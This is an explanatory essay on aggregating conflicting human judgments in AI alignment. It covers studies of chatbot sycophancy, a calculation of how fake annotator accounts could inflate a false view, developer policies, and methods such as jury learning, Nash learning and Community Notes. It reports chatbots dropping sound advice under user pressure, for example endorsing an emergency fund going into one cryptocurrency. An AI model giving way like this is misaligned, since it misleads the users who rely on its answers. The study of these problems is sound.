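Training on human comparisons encourages such agreement, which researchers call sycophancy. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite earlier findings that human raters, and the models trained on their judgments, sometimes prefer a well-written reply that agrees with the user to a correct one that does not. Training can greatly amplify even a slight preference. Suppose a chatbot initially gives the two replies equally often, and annotators choose the agreeable one 55 per cent of the time. After strong training (β = 10), the chatbot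 will give the agreeable reply about 88 per cent of the time.

To see how chatbots behave under pressure, Vishwarupe and colleagues wrote 198 two-step conversations on subjects such as health, money and work. In each, the user asks for guidance while expressing an opinion, then insists on a stronger version of that opinion without new evidence or argument. Three independent annotators judged whether the chatbot's second reply moved towards the user's opinion and, if so, why.

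| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 198 | 100 |
| Second reply moved towards the user | 73% | 81% |
| Share of revisions that gave in to pressure | 49% | 62% |
| Share of revisions based on a new reason | 18% | 11% |

The remaining revisions were mixed. The results show that both models often gave way, but the exact rates should be treated with some caution. In a third of the conversations, the user's opinion was broadly correct, so moving towards it could make the answer more accurate. The annotators also had to count a revision as giving in if its basis was unclear, which would tend to make the rates too high, although Vishwarupe and colleagues describe them as lower bounds.

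Vishwarupe and colleagues also combine the judgments into a score from 0 to 1, and report an average of 0.21 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. This doesn't fit their formula, which gives a conversation a score above zero only if the second reply acknowledges that its view is partial. Only 11.6 per cent of second replies did this, so the average could not exceed 0.116. The separate percentages are therefore a better guide. The researchers call the study illustrative, and newer models may behave differently.

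The models gave way to users most often on personal and professional questions, and least often on claims that someone could check. This is partly reassuring, because giving way is often right on matters of taste, such as when a user insists on a blunt reply. But many personal decisions depend on facts. In an example the researchers made up to explain their score, a user plans to put an entire emergency fund into one cryptocurrency. The chatbot warns that the investment is volatile, the user complains that it is too cautious, and the chatbot then endorses the plan. The user is entitled to decide what to do with the savings, but the investment is still as volatile as it was before the complaint.

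Vishwarupe and colleagues want chatbots in such conversations to acknowledge the limits of a view, point out when it conflicts with other reasonable views or with the evidence, and change position only for a reason. They doubt that ordinary training will teach chatbots to hold a position until given a reason to change it, since raters who judge one reply at a time will tend to reward the reply that ends the argument.

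### Manufactured dissent

If a chatbot gives space to every view that enough people express, an organised group has a reason to make a view look more popular than it is. Suppose a developer asks 1,000 people about a false claim, and ten of them believe it. The developer's rule is that any view with at least 5 per cent support gets a place in the answer. A group that adds x fake accounts succeeds when

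(10 + x) / (1,000 + x) ≥ 0.05,

which takes only 43 accounts. It would need 981 to outvote the people who reject the claim. A rule that protects small minorities is therefore much cheaper to exploit than majority voting. This is a calculation about incentives and not evidence that anyone has attacked a chatbot in this way.

The developer could not detect the group by repeating questions if its members answered consistently, and a method that groups people by their answers could misclassify them as a real minority. The developer would have to verify who the annotators are, or recruit them at random instead of accepting anyone who volunteers.

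Journalism has a version of the same problem. Suppose a reporter interviews one expert at random and then asks the opposing side for a comment. If the opposing side could find a credible spokesperson only when experts were divided, two conflicting comments would be a useful sign that the question was open. But if an interest group can pay for a spokesperson on any subject, readers see two sides whether or not experts are divided, and a chatbot that learns from such articles may get the same impression.

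### Where developers draw the line

AI developers have started to write down their rules on contested questions. *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants from its chatbot Claude. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, and the company's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains the reasoning behind it. A July 2025 US executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, set principles for the language models that federal agencies buy.

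| | Treatment of contested questions | Who decides | A case that stays unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's constitution | Present several perspectives where empirical or moral consensus is lacking | Anthropic writes the rule, and Claude applies it | Experts agree but the public does not |
| Model Spec | Be objective by default, and present other viewpoints on request | OpenAI sets limits, within which developers and users can adjust the defaults | A user wants only one side of a factual question |
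| US executive order | Acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory | Federal agencies, as customers | People disagree about which sources are reliable |

Anthropic wants Claude to be even-handed on political subjects and generally not to volunteer political opinions. It also wants Claude to be factually accurate on sensitive topics, and it considers deliberately vague answers given to avoid controversy dishonest. These aims are compatible, because Claude can openly decline to give an opinion on abortion while still answering a factual question about it. The phrase "lack of empirical or moral consensus" is harder to apply, because Anthropic does not say there whose consensus counts. The claim about carbon taxes is close to settled if experts' consensus counts, but if the public's does, any fact that enough people reject becomes a contested question.

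Under another clause, Claude's confidence should match the evidence, even where this is in tension with official scientific or government bodies. This protects against official error but gives Claude a good deal of discretion. Companies that build products on Claude can also turn off balanced perspectives for some purposes, such as one-sided arguments for debate practice.

OpenAI leaves more to the user. Its summary of the February 2025 Model Spec describes a balance between not steering people with an agenda and being willing to explore other perspectives. Users can override the rule about an objective point of view, according to the list of rules in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. OpenAI says that if its models chose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, OpenAI would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But leaving moral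 questions to users still requires somebody to decide which questions are moral, for example by judging that a claim about vaccines is a factual error and not another viewpoint.

The first of the executive order's two principles, truth-seeking, requires models to be truthful and to prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them not to slant answers towards ideological dogmas, and the order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its example. Supporters of such policies see them as a matter of fairness, so the order takes a side on a question they would call contested.

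A critique of the 2024 Model Spec, *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, suggests that a chatbot should separate empirical claims from value judgments instead of presenting "both sides". On the minimum wage, it could report that economists are divided over the effect on jobs, then explain that even if economists agreed, people might differ over how many lost jobs to accept in exchange for higher pay. This would avoid false balance on the facts without implying that the facts alone settle the policy.

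How a chatbot handles facts probably matters more than whether it gives political advice. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analyses 250,000 conversations from one week. About 5.75 per cent of US conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, but only about one in 10,000 included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. People more often asked questions that could help them decide for themselves, such as where candidates stood on an issue.

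### The case for keeping dissent

Those who favour preserving disagreement can reply that experts have been confidently wrong before. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid, and few believed the two Australian researchers who said bacteria caused most of them. The researchers were right and later won a Nobel Prize. If chatbots had existed then, one that stated only the consensus would have repeated the mistake to millions of people.

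This is a good argument against certainty, but a weaker one for treating both sides equally. Suppose that when nearly all experts agree, they are right 19 times out of 20. A chatbot that presents the two sides as equally likely will badly mislead people in nearly every case. One that expresses about 95 per cent confidence, and explains what the dissenters think and why, allows for the exception. PsyPost similarly distinguishes the right to be heard from an imagined right to be taken seriously. The ulcer researchers changed medicine by producing evidence, and a chatbot should respond to evidence too.

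The other reply, which is harder to answer, is about power. Whoever can label a view an error can remove it without arguing with the people who hold it. American psychiatrists classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, which presented a moral judgment as a medical finding. A few companies now make similar classifications for very large numbers of users. Anthropic calls its constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, objects in *Claude's Constitution Needs a Bill of Rights and Oversight* that the constitution lacks both limits on power and protection of fundamental rights.

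Vishwarupe and colleagues raise the same concern about their own test. A strict judge might accept only peer-reviewed evidence as a good reason for a chatbot to change its position, while another might also accept personal experience, indigenous knowledge or moral intuition. They suggest reporting how the results vary with the judge's standard. This would at least show the judge's assumptions, but on a question like vaccine safety, some standards are much better guides to the truth than others.

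Neither reply requires a chatbot to present errors as reasonable alternatives. The chatbot can give the best-supported answer while its developer keeps a record of the dissenting judgments and the reasons people gave for them. The developer can also publish the grounds for calling a view mistaken and let outsiders challenge them. If the dissenters turn out to be right, the developer can use the record to correct the answer.

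## How can conflicting judgments be represented or combined?

A developer who decides that a disagreement is a real conflict still has to decide what the system should do about it. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, distinguish three aims:

- **Overton pluralism:** the system presents all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, a political scientists' term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
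- **Steerable pluralism:** the system answers faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as a culture, a philosophy or a particular value.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the system gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

Wu and Bodhwani apply the three aims to an invented example of a city deciding whether to expand its car-free streets. In the example, 50 per cent of residents want a broad expansion, 30 per cent want an expansion with exemptions, and 20 per cent want to keep current access.

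| Aim | What the user receives | Where it would be useful |
|---|---|---|
| Overton | One reply that explains all three positions | A resident is making up their mind |
| Steerable | A case built on one priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | A campaigner is drafting a speech |
| Distributional | One position per reply, with broad expansion in half of all replies | A researcher is testing a survey before running it |

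No single output achieves all three. The Overton reply is the same for everyone and omits how many people hold each position, unless the developer adds the figures. A distributional system matches those figures across thousands of replies, but a fifth of users would read only the case for keeping current access.

Someone must also set the limits of each aim. Sorensen and colleagues call an answer reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Evidence matters when disagreement is treated as uncertainty about a right answer, and public support matters when it is treated as a conflict to be settled fairly. Because meeting either criterion is enough, a false claim that many people believe could count as reasonable. They recognise the risk of false balance and suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer.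 A developer would need to distinguish support from certainty, because 30 per cent support for a claim does not make it 30 per cent likely to be true.

Somebody has to decide which viewpoints a steerable system allows, and broad labels can turn into stereotypes. Distributional systems need a target population, and a general chatbot has no obvious one. They can also match the population overall while misrepresenting every group in it. Suppose 80 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another, equally large group favour a policy. A model that reverses the two figures will still give the correct overall support of 50 per cent.

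### When several answers are acceptable

Asking people for their favourite answer can make them seem more divided than they are. If 60 annotators prefer a warm reply and 40 a blunt one, nearly all 100 might still be content with either.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, tested this idea with 20 people in Malaysia. For each of 107 prompts, on subjects such as religion, language and working life, three participants marked each of three chatbot answers as acceptable or not. For 79 per cent of the prompts, at least two answers were each acceptable to two or more raters. On a prompt about solidarity with Gaza in the workplace, all three raters accepted an answer with pragmatic advice, and two of them also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations. A method that kept only the most widely accepted answer would discard the second answer.

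However, agreement between two of three raters is weak evidence of consensus, and only 21.5 per cent of prompts had more than one answer that all three accepted. Chance could also produce similar figures. Participants accepted 65 per cent of the answers they rated (625 of 963). If they had accepted answers independently and at random at that rate, about 80 per cent of prompts would have had two or more answers with majority support, and about 18 per cent would have had two or more with unanimous support. The counts therefore show that people were willing to accept several answers, but not that they agreed on which ones were good. Their written reasons are better evidence, because some describe a sensible case for the discarded answer.

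Some apparent conflicts between judgments come from unclear questions. Chua and colleagues give the example of asking when Malaysia became independent. Malaya gained independence in 1957, and Malaysia was formed in 1963, so a good reply can give both dates.

Asking people what they would accept is still an easy first step. If 95 of 100 people on a larger panel said they would accept the warm reply and only 60 said they would accept the blunt one, the developer would have a good reason to choose the warm one and much less conflict left to settle.

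### Choosing a jury

For decisions that must be the same for everyone, such as whether to remove a comment, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let the person running a system choose whose judgments should decide. Their method has four steps:

1. Annotators rate comments and report characteristics such as their gender, race and politics.
2. A model learns to predict how each annotator would rate a new comment, much as a film service predicts what each customer will like.
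3. A moderator describes a jury of 12. For example, the moderator of a forum for parents could reserve eight seats for parents, as Stanford HAI's *Who Decides?* (2022) suggests.
4. The software draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and uses the median of the 100 averages.

The model learned from 17,280 annotators' ratings of 107,620 social media comments, scored for toxicity from 0 to 4. Its predictions of individual ratings were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction per comment for everyone. Most of the improvement came from information about individual annotators rather than their groups. The gain was especially large for Black annotators, whose average error fell from 1.12 to 0.65.

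The fairness idea is that somebody should choose the decision-makers openly instead of inheriting them from a dataset. That choice can matter a great deal. Suppose members of a group that a comment targets would rate it 1.6 on average, everyone else would rate it 0.6, and the platform removes comments with a score above 1. A jury with k members of the targeted group gives an average of

(1.6k + 0.6(12 − k)) / 12 = 0.6 + k/12.

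The comment stays up if the jury has four members of the group and comes down if it has five. The software can search for the smallest change in a jury that would reverse its verdict, so a moderator can see how much the verdict depends on who is on the jury.

Gordon and colleagues asked moderators from Discord and Reddit to design juries for an imaginary platform. The 16 juries they could analyse had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the original annotator pool implied. On average, the juries' verdicts differed from the standard classifier's on 13.6 per cent of comments. People had disagreed more about those comments than about the rest.

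This figure probably overstates the effect of choosing a jury, because the standard classifier used a different model as well as a different mix of annotators. Some verdicts might have changed even if the moderators had kept the original mix. A fairer test would compare the chosen juries with juries that resembled the original annotators, using the same prediction model for both.

The moderators gave reasons that fit both readings of disagreement. Seven mentioned a group's relevant experience or knowledge, which would make its members better judges of the facts. Six mentioned marginalisation or historical harm, which is a reason to give people a stronger claim even if they know no more than anyone else. A jury seat counts the same whichever reason led to it, so the jury does not separate the two kinds of reason.

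Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a moderator can exclude a relevant group or choose racist jurors, and that the personal details needed to form juries could expose annotators' private lives. The jurors also never meet, so they cannot hear one another's reasons, and nobody asks them whether the model predicted their views correctly.

### Sorting people into types

A developer may not know which characteristics divide people, or may have no data on those characteristics. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) infer types of people from their comparisons. They start with several reward models and assign each person to the one that makes that person's choices most probable. They then retrain each model on the choices of the people assigned to it, and repeat both steps until the assignments stop changing. The procedure resembles Dawid and Skene's, except that it estimates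 what people want instead of how accurate they are.

In a test with 60 users simulated by GPT-4, 30 from each of two groups, the method placed every user in the correct group after four rounds. But GPT-4 followed written preferences, so each group was much more uniform than real people would be. The developers also set the number of types to two in advance. If they had set it to five, the software would have looked for five, and someone who likes warm replies about work but blunt ones about health would still have to fit into one of them.

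Personalised reward models avoid fixed types. According to Halpern and colleagues, one approach scores answers on a few shared components and learns how much weight each user puts on them. With two components, comfort and brevity, user u's score for answer y is

r_u(y) = w_u × comfort(y) + (1 − w_u) × brevity(y).

Suppose the warm reply scores 0.9 for comfort and 0.2 for brevity, and the blunt one scores 0.1 and 0.9. A user who gives comfort a weight of w = 0.7 and brevity the remaining 0.3 would score the warm reply 0.69 and the blunt one 0.34. For a user with w = 0.3, the scores are 0.41 and 0.66. The components come from everyone's data, so a handful of one person's choices may be enough to estimate that person's weight.

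*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies personalised reward models as a form of steerable pluralism. The idea is that it is fair to serve each user by their own standard. This works well for tone and length but doesn't help with a shared decision. Halpern and colleagues also warn that personalisation can narrow the information people see and reinforce what they already think, which is why some researchers want to limit it. A user who keeps choosing replies that repeat a false belief gives the system the same kind of signal as one who keeps choosing short replies.

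Another approach allows for differences in how firmly people hold their preferences. The usual model of comparisons gives everyone the same sensitivity to a difference in score. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, instead let it vary:

chance of preferring A = average over s of σ(s × (r(A) − r(B))),

where s is drawn from a distribution that training also estimates. With one small language model, this improved an overall measure of performance by 11.2 points over standard DPO. They also found that under standard DPO, educational groups with few comparisons tended to do worse than average, which the overall score concealed.

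But s is always positive in this model, so if A has the higher score, everyone leans towards A, some firmly and others only slightly. The model can represent 60 keen supporters of the warm reply and 40 people who hardly care. If those 40 firmly want the blunt reply, the model can represent them only as people who happened to choose against their own leaning.

### Helping the worst-off group

Once a developer has a reward model for each group, the groups' scores still have to produce one chatbot. Chakraborty and colleagues choose the policy that does best for the group it serves worst:

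maximise over π: (the lowest average reward of any group under π) − β × (distance of π from the original chatbot).

Here π is the chatbot's policy, or how often it gives each answer, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the original chatbot. In each round of training, the software finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot to raise that group's reward. The idea comes from egalitarian theories of justice, in which a society is judged by how its worst-off members fare.

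In their tests, an ordinary reward model predicted the choices of small groups poorly. When two simulated groups were the same size, it predicted 67 per cent of the first group's choices and 70 per cent of the second's. When the first group was ten times as large, it predicted 72 per cent of the first group's choices and 42 per cent of the second's. A chatbot trained with the reward model from the unequal groups beat the untrained chatbot in 55 per cent of comparisons by the larger group's standard and 45 per cent by the smaller group's. A chatbot trained for the worst-off group won 57.5 per cent by the larger group's standard and 60 per cent by the smaller group's.

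GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the results, on only 50 prompts, so these figures are weak evidence about real minorities. Another experiment hardly involved a conflict. Most simulated users wanted positive film reviews and the rest wanted short ones. Neither group minded what the other wanted, so a short, positive review pleased everyone.

The method has a greater downside when people want opposing things. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that 60 people value answer A at 1 and answer B at 0.1, while the other 40 value A at 0 and B at 0.2.

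| Rule | How often the chatbot gives A | Value to each of the 60 | Value to each of the 40 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Highest product of everyone's values | 56% | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Best for the worst-off group | 9% | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

Helping the worst-off group makes the outcome equal but cuts the average by more than two thirds. The product rule, which economists call Nash welfare, is a compromise. It avoids leaving anyone with nothing whenever possible, but also accounts for how much the 60 would lose. We cannot determine which of the three is fairest by measuring preferences.

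Comparisons alone also cannot identify the worst-off group, because they reveal only differences between scores. Adding 5 to all of one group's scores would not change any predicted choice, but it could change which group appears to be worst off. The developer therefore has to set a zero point for each group, and this affects who gets help. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* instead compares what each group gets with what it could get from the best mix of answers for that group alone.

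*SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) reports that training for the worst-off group served a minority less well as the minority's share of the data shrank. With few comparisons, the software estimates the group's preferences poorly, however much weight it gives them. The paper proposes using everyone's data to learn what the groups have in common, and each group's own data to learn only how it differs. *MPO* (2025) adds that balancing competing goals can make training unstable, and that training several reward models takes a lot of computation.

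### Nash learning from human feedback

Nash learning, named after the game theorist John Nash, does not give each answer a score. Developers first train a model that takes two answers and predicts what share of people would prefer one to the other. They then treat training as a game between two chatbots, each of which tries to produce the answer that more people prefer. The chatbot practises against versions of itself and moves towards the policy

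π* = the π that maximises the lowest value of P(π ≻ π′) over all rivals π′,

where P(π ≻ π′) is the chance that a random person prefers an answer from π to one from π′. In the ideal case, no rival can expect to win more than half the time.

The method is most distinctive when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose 40 people rank three answers A, B, C, another 35 rank them B, C, A, and 25 rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 65 to 35, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 60 to 40. Any chatbot that always gave the same answer would lose to a rival that gave another. The solution is to give A 50 per cent of the time, B 20 per cent and C 30 per cent. Against a rival that always gives A, for example, the chatbot's expected lead is

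0.2 × (0.35 − 0.65) + 0.3 × (0.60 − 0.40) = 0,

and the result is the same against B and C. These percentages are not the shares of people who rank each answer first, so the method is not a form of proportional representation.

The method's idea of fairness is that no alternative should be able to win a majority against the chatbot. The method also has the welfare guarantee mentioned earlier. If each person makes one comparison and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, its worst-case distortion is about as small as any method could achieve. When developers limit how far the chatbot can move from its original behaviour, the guarantee holds only relative to policies within the same limit.

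However, the guarantee concerns the average and does little for a minority that loses every vote. If 51 people prefer A to every other answer and 49 prefer B, unrestricted Nash learning gives A every time. The limit on how far the chatbot can move from its original behavior makes this less extreme, but only by keeping some of that behavior, which may not suit the minority either.

In ordinary reward training, extra copies of a bad answer can change which good answer wins. Exact copies don't affect the ideal solution in Nash learning, but Halpern and colleagues caution that near-copies still can, even when the differences are tiny.

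### Asking the public to write the rules

Developers can also ask people to agree on general principles instead of comparing thousands of answers. Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project tried this in 2023 in a project called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals using Polis, an online platform for large discussions. The software sorted participants into two groups by how they voted, and Anthropic used the statements with broad support in both groups to write a constitution. A language model then used that constitution to judge answers during training.

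Polis measures broad support by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement, so the rate in a group with 20 per cent of participants counts as much as the rate in a group with 80 per cent.

| Statement | Agreement in group 1 | Agreement in group 2 | Overall agreement | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 100% | 50% | 90% | 0.50 |
| Y | 90% | 80% | 88% | 0.72 |

Statement X would win an ordinary vote, but Y scores higher because the smaller group counts as much as the larger one. This reflects the idea that a rule for everyone should, in fairness, be acceptable to each group, whatever its size.

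The public's constitution shared roughly half of its ideas with the one Anthropic had written. The model trained on it did about as well on tests of language and mathematics as the model trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias on a standard test. These results suggest that public input need not make a chatbot less capable. They are weaker evidence about how to handle conflict, because the scoring rule leaves out the statements that divide people most. One group tended to want the AI to put the common good above individual preferences, while the other wanted it to put individual liberty first. Leaving both out avoids taking sides in the constitution, but the chatbot will still have to answer questions on which the two principles conflict.

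In its collective alignment work, published in August 2025, OpenAI asked about 1,000 people around the world to rank possible answers to value-laden questions and explain their choices. It then compared the rankings with its Model Spec. Participants mostly agreed with the rules. Where they did not, OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and adopted some of them. Unlike a search for consensus, this method keeps contested cases visible, but participants advised the company and had no vote on the result.

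Written principles also need interpreting. People who all agree with the rule that a chatbot should be "respectful" may have quite different replies in mind, and the model that applies the rule will choose between them.

### Community Notes

Community Notes, which millions of people see on the social network X, combines the two readings of disagreement. Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). A note appears publicly only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful.

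The core of the published algorithm predicts the rating that user u gives to note n:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the overall average level, and i_u is higher for generous raters. The product f_u × f_n represents viewpoint, and is positive when the user and the note are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The term i_n is how helpful people find the note after allowing for the other terms. The software estimates these numbers together from the ratings. It penalises large values, more heavily for i_n than for the viewpoint numbers, so it attributes ratings to viewpoint where it can. In the basic version, a note needs an i_n of at least about 0.40 to appear.

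In an invented example with two notes, μ + i_u is 0.4 for every rater. Half of the platform's raters have a viewpoint of +1 and half have −1, but different people happen to rate each note.

| | Note P | Note Q |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, i_n | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| Viewpoint, f_n | 0.50 | 0 |
| Predicted rating from the +1 side | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Predicted rating from the −1 side | 0.00 | 0.85 |
| Raters | 90 from the +1 side, 10 from the −1 side | 50 from each side |
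| Average rating | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Does it appear? | No | Yes |

Note P has the higher average only because so many of its supporters rated it. The algorithm attributes most of their high ratings to viewpoint and shows Q instead.

The viewpoint term fits the conflict reading because it treats some disagreement as a lasting difference between people and does not let the larger side win. The helpfulness term is closer to the uncertainty reading because it assumes that each note has a quality that people on both sides can recognise, and that more ratings will reveal it. The software infers the sides from the ratings by finding the division that best explains them, which need not be the one between left and right.

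The notes that appear seem mostly accurate. Allen, Desai and colleagues (2024) checked 205 notes about COVID-19 vaccines and judged about 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. Coverage is a much bigger problem. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had sued, examined 283 misleading posts about the 2024 US election for which volunteers had written accurate notes. It found that X did not show those notes to all users on 74 per cent of the posts.

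Some of the missing notes had too few ratings, but others are missing because of the algorithm's design. If one side accepts a fact and the other denies it, the algorithm will classify an accurate note about it as partisan. The system then treats an error as a conflict, and the side that is wrong can in effect veto the correction. Conversely, a note that repeats a mistake common to both sides could score well. The algorithm measures agreement across viewpoints, which often indicates accuracy but doesn't guarantee it.

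In July 2025, X began a trial that allowed AI programs to write notes, with people still deciding which ones appear. AI programs can respond quickly and cover far more posts. But one side can still block a note, and more notes will not help much if the raters are already too busy. Another risk is that a program trained on the ratings its notes receive would learn to write what both sides like, and when the truth is unwelcome to one side, the easiest way to do that may be to leave it out.

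### Who chooses the groups, weights and limits

Each method hands some decisions to software, but people still make the choices on which the software depends.

| Method | Groups | Weights | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jury learning | The moderator chooses from characteristics in the data | The moderator allocates seats | The platform decides what score leads to removal |
| Latent types and personal profiles | Software sorts people, using a number of types or components set by the developer | Users' own choices, for personal profiles | The developer decides how far a reply can adapt |
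| Training for the worst-off group | The developer names the groups, or software finds them | The worst-off group comes first | The developer sets the zero points and how far the chatbot can change |
| Nash learning | None | Comparisons count equally, so recruitment decides who has influence | The developer sets how far the chatbot can change |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Software sorts the people whom the organisers recruited | Groups count equally in the score for consensus | Anthropic writes the final constitution |
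| OpenAI's collective alignment | OpenAI chooses whom to ask | OpenAI weighs the replies against its own policies | OpenAI decides which changes to adopt |
| Community Notes | Software infers viewpoints from ratings | Software estimates them from ratings | X sets the threshold for showing a note |

A method that doesn't divide people into groups still affects how much each group's judgments count. Nash learning treats all comparisons alike, so if nine tenths of annotators come from one country, the majority view in that country will usually win. When software finds the groups, the developer still influences whose judgments count by choosing how many groups to look for and which people and questions to include in the data.

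Gordon and colleagues want organisations to publish the make-up of their juries and let people challenge it, much as lawyers in the United States can object to the improper removal of a juror. Organisations could also publish the number of types, the zero points and the threshold for a note, and let people challenge those. Gordon and colleagues also warn that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and then blame the jury for unpopular decisions. They think the organisation that deploys the system remains responsible for the system's decisions.

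## What if people differ in both beliefs and values?

People usually choose between two options based on what they expect each one to do and how much they would like the result. They can differ in both at once. A developer who treats their choices only as evidence about the right answer, or only as statements of what they want, can then go wrong even when everyone makes the same choice.

### A duel that both men want

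Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, imagine two gentlemen who have agreed to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. One will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each believes that he has at least an 85 per cent chance of winning. At exactly 85 per cent, the duel is worth

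(0.85 × 1) + (0.15 × −5) = 0.10

to each man by his own reckoning, so both prefer to fight.

The two men cannot both be right about their chances of winning, because their estimates add up to 170 per cent. Each needs a chance of more than five in six, or about 83 per cent, to make the duel worthwhile, so they would not both fight if they agreed on their chances. If p is the first man's true chance, the duel is worth 6p − 5 to him and 1 − 6p to his opponent, which adds up to −4 whatever p is.

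Neither reading of their votes reveals the problem. On the uncertainty reading, two votes for the duel are evidence that it is the better option. On the conflict reading, there is nothing to settle, because both men want the duel. Gilboa and colleagues argue only that the men's agreement gives society no good reason to favour the duel, not that anyone should stop it.

### Spurious unanimity

In economics, the Pareto principle is the rule that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, written in 1997, Mongin (2015) objects that people can share a preference for opposite reasons, which he calls spurious unanimity. In his view, a preference alone is not a reason for society to do anything, so an observer who wants to follow the people has to look at their reasons. If those reasons conflict, the observer has no basis for endorsing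 their shared preference.

His main example is a bridge between a poor, traditional country and a fast-growing neighbour. Some citizens want the old way of life gone and expect the bridge to end it. The others want it to survive and expect the bridge to bring only a little more convenience. Everyone supports the bridge, but one group will be badly disappointed.

The same thing can happen with chatbots. Suppose all 100 annotators prefer a warm reply to a blunt one. Half think warmth keeps users talking, and they want chatbots to provide company. The other half think warmth reassures users so that they log off sooner, and they want people to spend less time with chatbots. Because the annotators all vote the same way, no measure of disagreement would flag the item. Yet data on how long users stay could lead half the annotators to change their votes.

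Mongin extends his objection to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will both end the old way of life and make life more convenient. One group wants only the first effect and the other wants only the second. Each thinks the effect it likes outweighs the one it dislikes, so both support the bridge. Mongin would still call their agreement spurious. His objection is less persuasive here, because nobody has made a mistake or will regret the bridge, and many ordinary bargains have the same form.

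In *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue that a trade based on different tastes is acceptable because tastes cannot be wrong, whereas a trade based on incompatible beliefs suggests that somebody is mistaken. They would count unanimity only if a single set of beliefs could justify everyone's preference. By this test, unanimity counts for the bridge with known effects but not for the duel.

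### Harsanyi's theorem and its limits

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how to combine people's values. He assumed that each person, and society as a whole, ranks risky options by expected utility, which is the value of each outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. He also assumed that everyone agrees on the probabilities, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. Society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

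U = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ + a constant.

Roughly, the argument is that if two options give every person the same expected utility, society must value them equally, so society's valuation can depend only on people's expected utilities. Tossing a coin between two options gives each person the average of their two expected utilities, and it must also give society the average of its own two. A weighted sum of people's expected utilities has this property.

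The theorem does not determine the weights. Harsanyi took it as support for utilitarianism, the moral theory that the right choice maximises total well-being. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, notes that this interpretation is controversial, because a utility that describes someone's choices between risks may not measure their well-being. Harsanyi's theorem still offers a way around Arrow's theorem, because Harsanyi's combines utilities instead of rankings.

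The assumption of shared probabilities is essential. Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both probabilities and utilities, society generally cannot both follow all their unanimous preferences and maximise expected utility, unless it adopts one person's probabilities or one person's utilities. Under a stronger form of the Pareto principle, even adopting one person's probabilities or utilities does not make this possible.

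Suppose society's estimate of the first man's chance of winning the duel lies between the two men's own estimates, 15 and 85 per cent. If it gives the two men equal weight, it values either man's victory at −2, so it opposes the duel even though both men want it. It could favour the duel only if it gave one man more than 97 per cent of the weight and was almost as confident as he is that he will win.

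The difficulty can remain even when people's beliefs are vaguer. Some people consider a range of probabilities plausible and prefer an option only if it is better under all of them. According to *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025), society can respect all such people's preferences only if there is at least one set of probabilities that they all consider plausible. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) describes two politicians who consider the same range of probabilities plausible and can still reach a spurious agreement.

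### Pooling beliefs and values separately

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose to keep the Pareto principle only for options whose outcomes have probabilities that everybody agrees on. They prove that society's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probability for any event must be a weighted sum of individual probabilities. With equal weights, society in the duel example gives each man a 50 per cent chance of winning and values either victory at −2, so it prefers no duel.

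This repair requires each person's probabilities and utilities separately, but a vote, like any choice, reveals only their combination. A man who puts his chance at 85 per cent and values winning and losing at 1 and −5 expects 0.10 from the duel. So does a man who puts his chance at 50 per cent and values the outcomes at 1.7 and −1.5. Offering them a cash bet on the result would not cleanly separate their beliefs from their values, because neither could spend his winnings if he died. Dietrich explains that, in general, beliefs can't be recovered from choices without assuming that outcomes are worth the same to a person whatever the state of the world. Society also needs a common scale for utilities and a decision about how much weight each person's utilities get.

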